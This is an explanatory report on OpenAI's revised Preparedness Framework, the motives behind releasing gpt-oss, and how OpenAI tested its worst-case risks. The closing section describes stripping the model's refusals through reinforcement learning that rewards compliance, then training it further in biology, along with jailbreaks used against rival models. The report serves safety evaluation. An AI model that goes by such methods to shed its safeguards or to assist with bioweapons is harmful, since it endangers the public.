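They applied the steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six, including the one on disinformation. An incomplete analysis cannot show by itself that open models increase the danger, though it may still be right that the danger exists.

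A marginal-risk test does not always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues thought open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. People could already make these in Photoshop, but open image models required no skill, and anyone could fine-tune one on a particular person. Victims had already suffered clear harm.

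Some of the co-authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness, such as Meta and Hugging Face, but they acknowledged the limits of their method. It does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. It also depends on good evidence about existing risk, which was scarce. They cited OpenAI's biology study as finding that language models do not significantly increase access to dangerous information, although the study's result was inconclusive.

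President Biden ordered the NTIA to report on open weights. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the agency considered restricting them, monitoring them or simply promoting openness. It chose monitoring in July 2024, and advised the government to watch for risks without imposing restrictions.

This advice applied to the models of the time. NTIA wanted the government to keep the option of limiting access later, and admitted that its report offered little insight into future models. The agency wrote that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult" (quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House*, 2024).

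When the evidence is this thin, the burden of proof matters a great deal. The NTIA wanted evidence of danger before the government restricted a release, while OpenAI's policy required the company to look for danger before it released anything. The two positions are compatible, since a company can hold itself to a higher standard than the law does. The NTIA's advice left OpenAI free to publish weights but gave it no new reason to do so.

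### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI revised the framework on 15 April 2025, about two weeks after announcing that it would release an open-weight language model. Under the revision, OpenAI tracked a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allowed, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm counted as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

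| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Condition for release | Medium risk or below after safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, if the model reaches High |
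| Tests of fine-tuned versions | Part of worst-case testing for all models | Expected if OpenAI will release the weights |
| Response to a rival's risky release | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on conditions |

Some of these changes were smaller than they sounded. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, after previously ruling out anything above medium risk. But the old limit applied to a model's risk after safeguards, so OpenAI could already release a model with a higher initial risk if safeguards lowered that risk to medium or below.

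Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer had to test fine-tuned models. The requirement was reduced for models behind an API, but it still applied to open weights, because OpenAI wrote that its tests should match the access users would get and gave the example of fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights. It also listed releasing weights among the changes that can trigger a new review.

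### How deception dropped out of the test

Persuasion was the category closest to OpenAI's 2019 fears that GPT-2 would automate fake news and fake comments. In the first framework, OpenAI worried that a model could make persuasive writing almost free to produce. It would rate a model "high" if the model was as persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a whole country. OpenAI's first worked example was a model that scored "high" in persuasion, and it named foreign disinformation groups among those likely to steal such a model.

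In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its five criteria. It did not address each one, but it pointed to the definition of severe harm. A rigged election could do enormous damage without killing anyone or causing a measurable economic loss. But the earlier framework had set a similarly high bar of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. The main change was in OpenAI's view of whether persuasion could reach that bar.

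OpenAI argued that many of the problems needed solutions across society, such as standards for labelling where content comes from. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it added that it would deal with persuasion by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse of its products.

Critics thought OpenAI was becoming less cautious at the wrong time. Oren Etzioni, whose organisation TrueMedia made tools against manipulated media, told Goldman and Kahn that language models were becoming more persuasive and wondered whether OpenAI was just pursuing revenue. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said that persuasion could be especially dangerous for children or in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their models came close to posing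 them.

A safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change anonymously. He thought persuasion was hard to measure before release and harder to define than help with a biological or cyber attack, so handling it through the terms of service made sense. Persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories.

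This defence works much better for ChatGPT than for an open model, because OpenAI cannot enforce its terms on downloaded copies. With the change, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its pre-release tests for open-weight models and relied instead on controls that stop working once the weights are out.

The gpt-oss model card shows the effect. OpenAI reported tests in the three tracked categories and fine-tuned the model to be dangerous only in biology and cybersecurity. It included disinformation in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The larger model avoided unsafe answers to 99.3% of prompts in a group that combined abuse, disinformation and hate. But this test measured the model as published, and a propagandist could fine-tune it to remove the refusals. OpenAI reported no experiment like Middlebury's fine-tuning of GPT-2 on extremist texts.

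A persuasion test might not have changed the decision to release gpt-oss. Open models could already write fluent propaganda, and the influence operations OpenAI caught in 2024 had not gained much of an audience by using its tools. Still, OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because it might help people deceive each other on a large scale, and it released gpt-oss, which writes far better, under a policy that no longer treated that risk as a reason to withhold a model.

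### The clause about rivals

The other disputed change let OpenAI weaken its safeguards if another company released a model with High or Critical capability and did not protect it comparably. OpenAI would first have to confirm this and judge that weakening its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce that it was weakening them and keep them stronger than the other company's.

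Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Goldman and Kahn in response to the new framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were "carved in stone". The conditions partly answer this criticism, since a company that stays safer than its worst rival is at least not leading that race. But being safer than a reckless competitor is a low standard, and OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

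OpenAI did not need the clause for gpt-oss, because it concluded that the model fell short of High even after malicious fine-tuning. It would also be hard to use the clause for open weights, because OpenAI could not guarantee that a downloaded model's safeguards would stay stronger than the rival's.

Rivals' models affected the gpt-oss decision because OpenAI compared the model's biological capabilities with those of other companies' open models. But a rival's new model could not raise the threshold for High capability in biology, which OpenAI defined by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021.

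### Whether the test had kept earlier models closed

By OpenAI's account, its models had been passing the most important parts of this test for some time. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It had told the NTIA much the same a year earlier. These statements make it unlikely that OpenAI was keeping the weights of GPT-3 or GPT-4 private in 2024 because it feared a catastrophe. They do not prove that each model would have passed after determined fine-tuning, and OpenAI had other safety reasons for keeping models behind an API, such as catching ordinary hackers.

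The test became more important in 2025. OpenAI expected models that could pose severe risks to arrive soon, and that summer it classified ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as High capability in biology, according to *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. OpenAI could offer such a system on its own servers with safeguards, but publishing the weights of an equally capable model would have been much harder to reconcile with its policy. OpenAI therefore had a stronger safety reason to keep its best models closed than it had with GPT-4.

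## What led OpenAI to announce an open model in 2025?

On 31 March 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight language model with reasoning abilities in the coming months. OpenAI was still developing the model, so it can't have based the announcement on tests of the model. Two months earlier, Altman had said that rethinking the company's approach to openness was not its highest priority.

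| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases its reasoning model R1 |
| 31 January | Altman writes that OpenAI has been "on the wrong side of history" on openness |
| 13 March | OpenAI sends the White House its proposals for an AI Action Plan |
| 31 March | Altman announces the open model |
| June | Altman postpones it, citing a research advance |
| 11 July | Altman postpones it again, citing safety tests |
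| 23 July | The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan, which supports open models |
| 5 August | OpenAI releases gpt-oss |

### From DeepSeek's R1 to the announcement

OpenAI sold access to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In 2022, Altman had wanted to give away a model, partly to make it harder for new rivals to raise money. Now a rival, DeepSeek, was letting anyone download R1, a reasoning model that was close to what OpenAI sold and had a reputation for low cost.

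On 31 January, Altman and his colleagues took questions on Reddit. One user asked whether OpenAI would consider "releasing some model weights, and publishing some research", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on “The Wrong Side of History”*. Altman replied that the company was discussing it, and that he personally thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history and needed "a different open source strategy". He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that it was "not our current highest priority".

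The question did not mention DeepSeek, but another user asked whether DeepSeek had changed Altman's plans. He answered that R1 was "a very good model" and that OpenAI would keep a smaller lead than in previous years. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) combined the two answers in its headline and attributed the need for a new strategy to the "DeepSeek shock". The timing makes that a reasonable inference, but Altman did not say it in either answer.

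In the same session, OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, made the more modest suggestion that the company might open older models no longer at the cutting edge, according to Business Today's *CEO Sam Altman admits to OpenAI being on wrong side of history* (2025). OpenAI eventually trained a new model for the purpose that performed nearly as well as one it was still selling.

On 31 March, Altman wrote that OpenAI had long been considering an open model, but that "other priorities took precedence". "Now it feels important to do," he added. TMTPost's *Sam Altman Announces OpenAI's First Open-Weight AI Model in Years* (2025) reproduces the post. His claim that the idea was an old one is credible, given the 2022 plan. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, also recalled in *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases* (2025) hearing from people at OpenAI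 in autumn 2023 about substantial discussions of a return to openness.

R1 therefore didn't give OpenAI the idea, but it may have made the idea more urgent. R1 was already out when Altman called the matter a lower priority, so its release alone doesn't explain the change by the end of March. Altman didn't explain it either. Perhaps OpenAI needed those weeks to see how its customers reacted, or perhaps the people who disagreed with him changed their minds. OpenAI was still able to attract investors. It announced the model on the same day as a $40 billion funding round that valued it at $300 billion, though Singh reported that it would receive the full amount only if it became a for-profit company by the end of the year.

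OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, gave a fuller explanation, which Lambert quotes. Lightcap wrote that OpenAI was releasing the model mainly because developers and many business and government customers "have asked for it". Some wanted to fine-tune a model for a specialised task or control how fast it responded. Others needed to run it on their own premises or keep full control of their data. He added only at the end that the release mattered for "the US and the world".

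OpenAI also put a form on its website to ask developers which open models they had used and what they wanted from a new one, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first ‘open-weights’ model since 2019* (2025). Many people mocked the form, but Lambert took it as a sincere attempt to find out what an API could not do. Altman promised developer events in San Francisco, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, where people could later try prototypes.

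### What customers were already using

At the launch in August, OpenAI researcher Chris Cook told journalists that the great majority of the company's customers were "already using a lot of open models". *Openai gpt oss open model release*, thevergetoday's copy of a report from The Verge, quotes him as saying that OpenAI "wanted to plug that gap". If Cook was right, most of OpenAI's customers already had another supplier for some of their work. He gave no figures, so it is unclear how much business was at stake.

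The available accounts of which models developers used are also based on impressions rather than market-share data. In July, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* that start-ups were building mostly on Qwen, the open models of the Chinese company Alibaba, while larger firms hesitated to use Chinese models. Meta's Llama had been the main American alternative but had fallen behind over the previous year, according to *OpenAI launches two open AI reasoning models*, a TechCrunch report reposted by BusinessGhana. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had also signalled that the company would publish fewer models, as Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* noted.

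This left an opening for a strong American open model. Altman had begun competing with Meta in March, when he promised on X not to do "anything silly" like barring services with more than 700 million monthly users, as Llama's licence did.

Two outside observers thought the reasons went well beyond DeepSeek. In Goldman (2025), *Why OpenAI caved to open-source on the same day*, Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks argued that value was moving from the models to the systems that businesses build around them. A bank might refuse to let customer data leave its own computers, and a manufacturer might want AI in machines with no internet connection. An open model would let OpenAI take part in such projects. Rao did not see the announcement as a big reaction to DeepSeek, but he warned that if OpenAI ignored open-source developers, it would "lose a lot of influence, goodwill, and community innovation".

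Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, said that an open model could help OpenAI sell its closed ones. A customer might want some work done in the cloud and some on a laptop or robot, but OpenAI could supply only the cloud part. Google could already offer both, with its closed Gemini models and its smaller open Gemma models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar point at the launch when he called the open models "complementary" to the company's other products.

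Rao's employer, Databricks, had something to gain because it was among the platforms that offered gpt-oss at launch. But his examples match what Lightcap had described, and OpenAI's early partners did try running the models on their own premises.

The release also let other cloud companies offer OpenAI's technology. Until then, its models had run only in its own and Microsoft's data centres, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Amazon offered gpt-oss from the start. Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025) reported that Amazon expected the models to give customers three times as much performance for the price as a comparable Google Gemini model, and five times as much as DeepSeek's. These estimates came from a company that was selling the computing to run the models.

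OpenAI declined to compare gpt-oss with DeepSeek or Qwen, telling reporters that it was confident in the comparisons with its own models and would leave the rest to others. The omission was odd if customers were choosing between gpt-oss and Chinese models, some of which had recently beaten American ones on important reasoning tests. Goldman reported that OpenAI described the release as a proactive effort to give users what they wanted. That explanation overlaps with competition as a motive, because customers had more reason to ask for open models once DeepSeek and Alibaba had shown how good they could be.

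### Why a free model cost OpenAI little

Giving away a model can cost a company revenue if customers stop paying for its other models. Let V(b) be what a customer gains in a year from OpenAI's best hosted model, and p what the customer pays for it. Let V(g) be the gain from the best free model, and h the cost of running it. The customer keeps paying OpenAI as long as

V(b) − p > V(g) − h.

Suppose a firm gains $100,000 from OpenAI's hosted model and pays $40,000 for it, netting $60,000. A rival's free model would bring in $70,000 and cost $20,000 to run, netting $50,000, so the firm stays with OpenAI. If OpenAI gives away a model worth $85,000 to the firm, with the same running cost, the firm nets $65,000 by switching, and OpenAI loses $40,000 in revenue. But if OpenAI also launches a better hosted model worth $115,000 at the old price, the firm nets $75,000 by staying, so it keeps paying.

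In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss days before its new closed model, GPT-5, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Unveils First Open-Weight Models Since GPT-2, Run on Common Hardware*. Customers who wanted the best model still had to pay for it. But the timing was partly accidental, because OpenAI had first planned to release the open model by the end of June.

The loss is also small when the customer could not have used the hosted model or would have left anyway. A hospital that is not allowed to send its records to OpenAI's servers would not have paid for GPT-5. And if a free Qwen model is already good enough for a firm, OpenAI loses nothing more by offering a free model too.

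Releasing gpt-oss put some of OpenAI's revenue at risk. The larger model performed almost as well as o4-mini, which OpenAI was selling, and Amazon expected gpt-oss to give twice as much performance per dollar as OpenAI's comparable models. Customers who used o4-mini for simple, high-volume work had a good reason to switch. In the spring, Rao and Lambert had both predicted that OpenAI would limit the model's size to avoid losing sales, and Lambert guessed it would have about 30 billion weights. The larger model has 117 billion, but it uses only 5.1 billion of them for each fragment of text, which makes it much cheaper to run than its size suggests.

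Developers still had reasons to pay for OpenAI's API after the gpt-oss release. The gpt-oss models handle only text, and the launch announcement recommended the API to developers who wanted image support, built-in tools or easy integration with OpenAI's platform.

OpenAI also gave away few secrets. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, pointed out that OpenAI had built gpt-oss only from publicly known components. OpenAI wrote that it had used techniques informed by o3 and other advanced internal models, so users benefited somewhat from those techniques without learning what they were. Aleksa Gordic, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told Goldman that companies in this position want to minimise the risk to their business while being as useful as possible to the public.

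A rival can still learn from a model's output. There were signs that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on the output of OpenAI's o1, and in January OpenAI called it "critically important" to protect the most capable American models from competitors. OpenAI later released gpt-oss with its full written reasoning visible, which gives imitators a lot to copy. It could accept this more easily for gpt-oss than for its best model.

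The direct cost was also small. The larger model's final training run would have cost roughly $6 million, a tiny fraction of the money OpenAI raised that spring. Altman called the models "the result of billions of dollars of research", but OpenAI had done most of that research for products it was still selling.

### American AI and democratic AI

OpenAI was also trying to influence the new administration in Washington. In March it responded to the White House's request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. In the covering letter, Chris Lehane (2025), who ran OpenAI's global affairs, contrasted "democratic AI", led by America, with the "authoritarian AI" of the Chinese Communist Party, and described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He wrote that R1 was at best on par with several American models, but showed that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing".

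The submission said little about open models and mostly made other requests, including relief from state laws and a right to train on copyrighted material. Lehane wrote that making open models available to developers in countries that chose democratic AI would strengthen America's advantage. He called open versus closed AI "a false choice" because the country needed both, and wrote that any controls on model weights should allow for the benefits of spreading American models. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* argued that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became widely known.

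Lehane did not mention that OpenAI might release an open model, though Altman announced one 18 days later. If OpenAI had planned the release mainly to please the White House, Lehane would probably have mentioned it there. OpenAI may not have decided yet, or it may have wanted to save the news for developers.

On the day of the announcement, Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that America needed a balance between open and closed models for democratic AI to prevail. He argued that open models would spread democratic principles, while closed ones had safeguards that protected America's strategic advantage and prevented misuse. "They're definitely talking out of both sides," Rao told Goldman. The two claims are compatible if OpenAI opens only models weaker than its best, as it did.

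The administration published its plan on 23 July. The table compares the plan's language on open models with OpenAI's language before and after that date. The plan's text comes from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. OpenAI's later wording comes from its *Open weights and AI for all* (2025).

| | OpenAI, 13 March | Action Plan, 23 July | OpenAI, 5 August |
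|---|---|---|---|
| Whose values | "democratic principles America has always stood for" | "founded on American values" | "American innovation and values", "democratic norms" |
| Why open models matter abroad | They strengthen America's advantage | They could become "global standards" and have "geostrategic value" | The country with the most widely adopted models "shapes the global standards" |
| Open or closed | "a false choice" | "fundamentally up to the developer" | Repeats the March sentence |

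OpenAI's language moved closer to the administration's after the plan came out, especially on global standards. In August it praised the plan by name and wrote that its open models were "designed to meet that moment" by aligning with US policy priorities. OpenAI can't literally have designed them to meet the plan, because it had announced the model 16 weeks earlier and had intended to launch it the week before the plan came out. At most, it had designed the models around priorities it expected the government to adopt.

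OpenAI may have expected the Trump administration to support open models. In January, the company was trying to improve its relationship with Washington, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman: OpenAI Has Been On the 'Wrong Side of History'*. In March, Lehane called the administration "incredibly accessible" on AI strategy (Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*), so he may have known what officials were thinking. But their support for open models was not certain. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called it unexpected, because some officials worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) also described it as a surprise.

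The plan gave OpenAI little material reason to publish weights, either. The administration left the choice to developers and promised only a "supportive environment". The proposed actions mainly aimed to give academics and start-ups more access to computing power and to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. The plan did not offer companies payment for releasing open models or threaten to penalize them for keeping their models closed.

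OpenAI may also have influenced the plan. Its submission allowed officials to reuse its contents in the plan without attribution, and both documents present open models as a way to spread American technology. But other companies also made submissions, and the Biden administration's NTIA had already taken a fairly favourable view of open weights in 2024, so the resemblance doesn't show that officials copied OpenAI.

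OpenAI had made part of its argument before DeepSeek released R1 and before the second Trump administration began. In its March 2024 comment to the NTIA, OpenAI wrote that "the best American AI ecosystem will include both" open weights and APIs. By 2025 it put far more emphasis on competition with China.

How much OpenAI emphasized the national interest depended on the audience. In March, Lightcap put customers first and the national interest last. OpenAI's launch announcement in August, which was mainly for developers, had one sentence near the end about "democratic AI rails". OpenAI's *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025), a newsletter from its policy staff on the same day, put the "geopolitical upside" ahead of the economics. This is what one would expect if OpenAI had several reasons for the release and chose the most suitable one for each audience. These statements are therefore weak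 evidence that policy caused the decision, though they are good evidence that OpenAI used policy language to present it.

TechCrunch's launch report took a middle view, saying OpenAI hoped "to curry favor with developers and the Trump administration alike". Winning the administration's favor is plausible as a secondary motive, but nobody has produced a message in which an official asked OpenAI for an open model or OpenAI's leaders gave Washington's approval as their reason.

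The political and commercial motives are hard to separate because governments were also customers. In May, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help governments build data centres and offer local versions of ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that such expansion would be important to making OpenAI's huge investments pay off. In August, OpenAI added gpt-oss to the programme and suggested that it would give undecided "swing states" a reason to build on democratic AI. A government that must keep its data inside the country might choose an open model for the same practical reason as a bank, and could later buy other services from OpenAI.

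### Could the tests still have stopped the release?

When Altman announced the model in March, he promised that OpenAI would evaluate it under its Preparedness Framework before release and "do extra work given that we know this model will be modified post-release", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years*. OpenAI published the results of that work on launch day, more than four months later. Until then, the public did not know whether the model was safe to release.

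When OpenAI announced the model in March, it had no evidence about this model's safety, so the later test results can explain why it went ahead in August but not why it set out to release an open model. The tests could still be meaningful after an early announcement, just as drug companies announce products that later fail their trials. OpenAI also had some reason for optimism, since it believed in the spring that even its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks without safeguards.

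The first delay was over a research advance, not safety. In June, Altman wrote that the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). The Decoder reported that the release would move from the end of June to later in the summer. If the advance changed the model itself, OpenAI would have had to repeat at least some of its tests on the new version, with little time before the next planned date.

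On 11 July, Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch the model the following week but needed "time to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas", and was not sure how long this would take (BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*). Once the weights were out, he added, "they can't be pulled back". He also wrote, "This is new for us and we want to get it right" (Gizmodo's *OpenAI hits pause on its Meta killer*). OpenAI had never published the weights of a language model nearly as capable as this one. Aidan Clark, one of its research leaders, wrote that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model later.

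Some people suspected other reasons for the delay. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* noted that Moonshot, a Chinese company, released a strong open model called Kimi K2 that same week. OpenAI might have wanted time to improve its own model before people compared the two. Clark's remark that the bar for an open release was high could refer to quality as well as safety. But there is no direct evidence for this theory, and OpenAI had given a research reason for its previous delay, though a company would be less willing to admit falling behind a rival than to announce a discovery.

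If Altman's explanation was true, safety work could change the schedule. OpenAI gave up its launch date a few days beforehand without setting a new one, and accepted headlines about an indefinite delay. It had also chosen that date before it was satisfied with the tests, so release was the default unless testing turned up a reason to change it.

The delay is much weaker evidence of whether a bad result would have led OpenAI to cancel the release. A company would have paused to finish the tests if it was prepared to abandon the model, but also if it was determined to publish it and wanted a complete safety report. On paper, OpenAI's policy could have blocked the release if the model had reached the High level, though the company's leadership would still have made the final decision.

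By July, cancelling would have been embarrassing and awkward because OpenAI had promised the model publicly, consulted developers about it and prepared the launch with outside companies. In its August announcement, OpenAI named 14 platforms that would offer the models and four chip companies that had helped make them run well. Even after a bad result, though, OpenAI could have kept its promise to developers in some form without publishing the models as they were. It could have removed more dangerous material from the training data and trained the model again, or released only the smaller version. Either would have meant a longer delay or a weaker model.

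OpenAI did not have to make that choice, because it concluded that even the maliciously fine-tuned versions did not reach the High capability threshold. It released both models on 5 August, about three weeks after the release date it had missed.

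## How did OpenAI test the worst case for gpt-oss?

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers trained the larger model to stop refusing dangerous requests, then gave one version extra training in biology and another in hacking. They compared the results with those of human experts and other AI models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) outlines this method, called malicious fine-tuning.

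Developers of other recent open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, had estimated possible harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. That rate covers only the published version, not versions a determined attacker could make from it. OpenAI had told the NTIA in 2024 that tests should also cover modified versions, and gpt-oss was the first open-weight language model it released after that.

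### The models and their built-in safeguards

Both gpt-oss models handle only text and reason step by step before they answer. OpenAI describes their design in the model card as a mixture of experts. Each of the larger model's 36 layers contains 128 blocks of weights called experts, which have nothing to do with the human experts in the tests below. For each fragment of text, a component called a router scores all 128 blocks, and the model uses only the four with the highest scores. If sᵢ is the score of block i and Eᵢ(x) is its output, the layer computes

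Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(x), where gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ),

and both sums run over the four chosen blocks. These blocks hold 114.7 billion of the model's 116.8 billion weights. Using 4 out of 128 brings that down to 3.6 billion, and the parts that are always in use raise the total to 5.1 billion. The smaller model uses 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion weights at a time.

Users can choose how long the models reason. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, the larger model scores 67.1% at the low setting and 80.1% at the high one. OpenAI used the high setting throughout its attack experiments. The table gives scores in per cent from OpenAI's original model card and includes two closed reasoning models for comparison, o4-mini and the stronger o3.

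| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 71.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 83.3 |
| MMLU (college-level exams) | 85.3 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 60.7 | 62.4 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 42.5 | 57.6 | 50.1 | 59.8 |

The larger model performs roughly as well as o4-mini overall, though it is weaker in software and stronger in health. OpenAI applied malicious fine-tuning only to this model because the smaller one is less capable.

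OpenAI used a filter it had made for an earlier model, GPT-4o, to remove hazardous material, especially on biology, from the training text for gpt-oss. It also roughly halved the text from several biology-related sources. Later it trained the models to refuse requests that break its policies. The models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, but were worse at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them.

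An attacker can train refusals away, so reducing the biology text in the training data should matter more for an open model. OpenAI found little sign that it had made a difference. The company had halved this text for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, so it expected o4-mini to do better on biology tests. When it removed o4-mini's refusals, the two models scored about the same. Wallace and colleagues concluded that reducing the data had not produced an easy gain in safety. They added that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. Both conclusions are tentative because the two models also differ in other ways.

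### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

OpenAI simulated an attacker who has technical skill, understands machine learning, can collect specialised data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. This attacker can train gpt-oss a good deal further but can't build a model of the same quality from scratch.

The final training run of gpt-oss-120b would have cost roughly $6 million, so a budget of $1 million would pay for about a sixth of it and $7 million for all of it. An attacker at the upper end of this range mostly lacks the expertise to build such a model and the money for all the experiments before a successful run.

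Stopping at this level makes sense because a government or company that can train its own model as good as gpt-oss gains little from OpenAI's. But the limit leaves out some possibilities. METR (2025), an evaluation organisation that reviewed the method, gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

OpenAI's researchers had advantages that few attackers would have. They used the company's own training system, built for its reasoning models, and got some of their data from work with biosecurity specialists. Wallace and colleagues noted that assembling this data took more expertise than a novice would have. This matters because the High threshold in biology depends on how much a model helps novices create a known biological threat. However, a skilled person could do the training and give the resulting model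 to novices.

OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third category in its Preparedness Framework. A model would reach the High level in this category if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The company judged gpt-oss to be far from that level and thought a little more training was unlikely to close the gap. It did test the model in this category without the extra training, and o3 and o4-mini did better on every test.

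### Removing the refusals

The researchers started with a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, a snapshot of its weights from shortly before the end of training. They then used reinforcement learning, the same general technique that OpenAI had used to teach the model to reason. The model writes many answers, a scoring system gives each one a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded answers more likely. In symbols, training looks for weights w that increase

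E[ r(x, y) ],

the average reward r for an answer y that the model with weights w gives to a request x. Most of the skill lies in choosing r. Normal safety training rewards the model for refusing an unsafe request, while OpenAI now rewarded it for complying.

The model's refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA. This was unsurprising, because other researchers had already removed refusals from open models by simpler means, and people had posted "uncensored" versions of several such models online. But it showed that OpenAI could not count on refusals in its assessment. They would have given some lasting protection if removing them had damaged the model's abilities, because an attacker would have had to choose between an obedient model and a capable one.

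Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that publishing the method might help attackers. They described it only in general terms and did not release the altered weights.

### Extra training in biology

For the biology version, OpenAI continued the reinforcement learning and gave the model a web browser, because its earlier work had shown that browsing considerably improves results on tests of biological risk. The researchers trained the model to alternate between reasoning and looking things up. The training questions came from public collections, OpenAI's own collections and data it had used for Deep Research, a product that searches the web and writes reports.

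In early experiments, gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. OpenAI therefore had o3 insert mistakes into existing protocols, then trained gpt-oss to find them.

The researchers measured the results with four tests. None involved laboratory work, and most used harmless questions to stand in for the skills that someone making a weapon would need. The table gives the percentage scores from Wallace and colleagues. The fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 could browse the web, and OpenAI had removed the refusals from both. The other models could not browse and had no extra training.

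| Test | Human experts | gpt-oss before | gpt-oss after | o3 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen 3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 68.0 | 75.7 | Within about a point of gpt-oss after training | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | About 20 | 0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 |
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 |
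| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 |

R1-0528 is an updated version of the DeepSeek model that had impressed Altman in January. Moonshot made Kimi K2, and Alibaba made Qwen 3 Thinking.

The **tacit knowledge** test is a set of multiple-choice questions about things that people usually learn from colleagues or their own experiments because they are hard to find in writing. OpenAI made it with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific and never published the questions, so they cannot have been in the models' training data. Experts would score 80% if they voted on each answer, while an individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. Every model scored above 63% but none above 80%, so whether they had reached "expert level" depended on the baseline.

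The long-form questions cover the same five stages of creating a biological threat as OpenAI's earlier study of GPT-4. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals, its score was more than three times that of the experts. R1-0528 and Qwen 3 Thinking scored slightly higher without any fine-tuning, although the researchers had to use jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get around refusals by other models. The differences between the fine-tuned gpt-oss and the three rival open models were small enough to be noise. For written information about biological threats, gpt-oss therefore gave attackers nothing they could not get from an existing open model.

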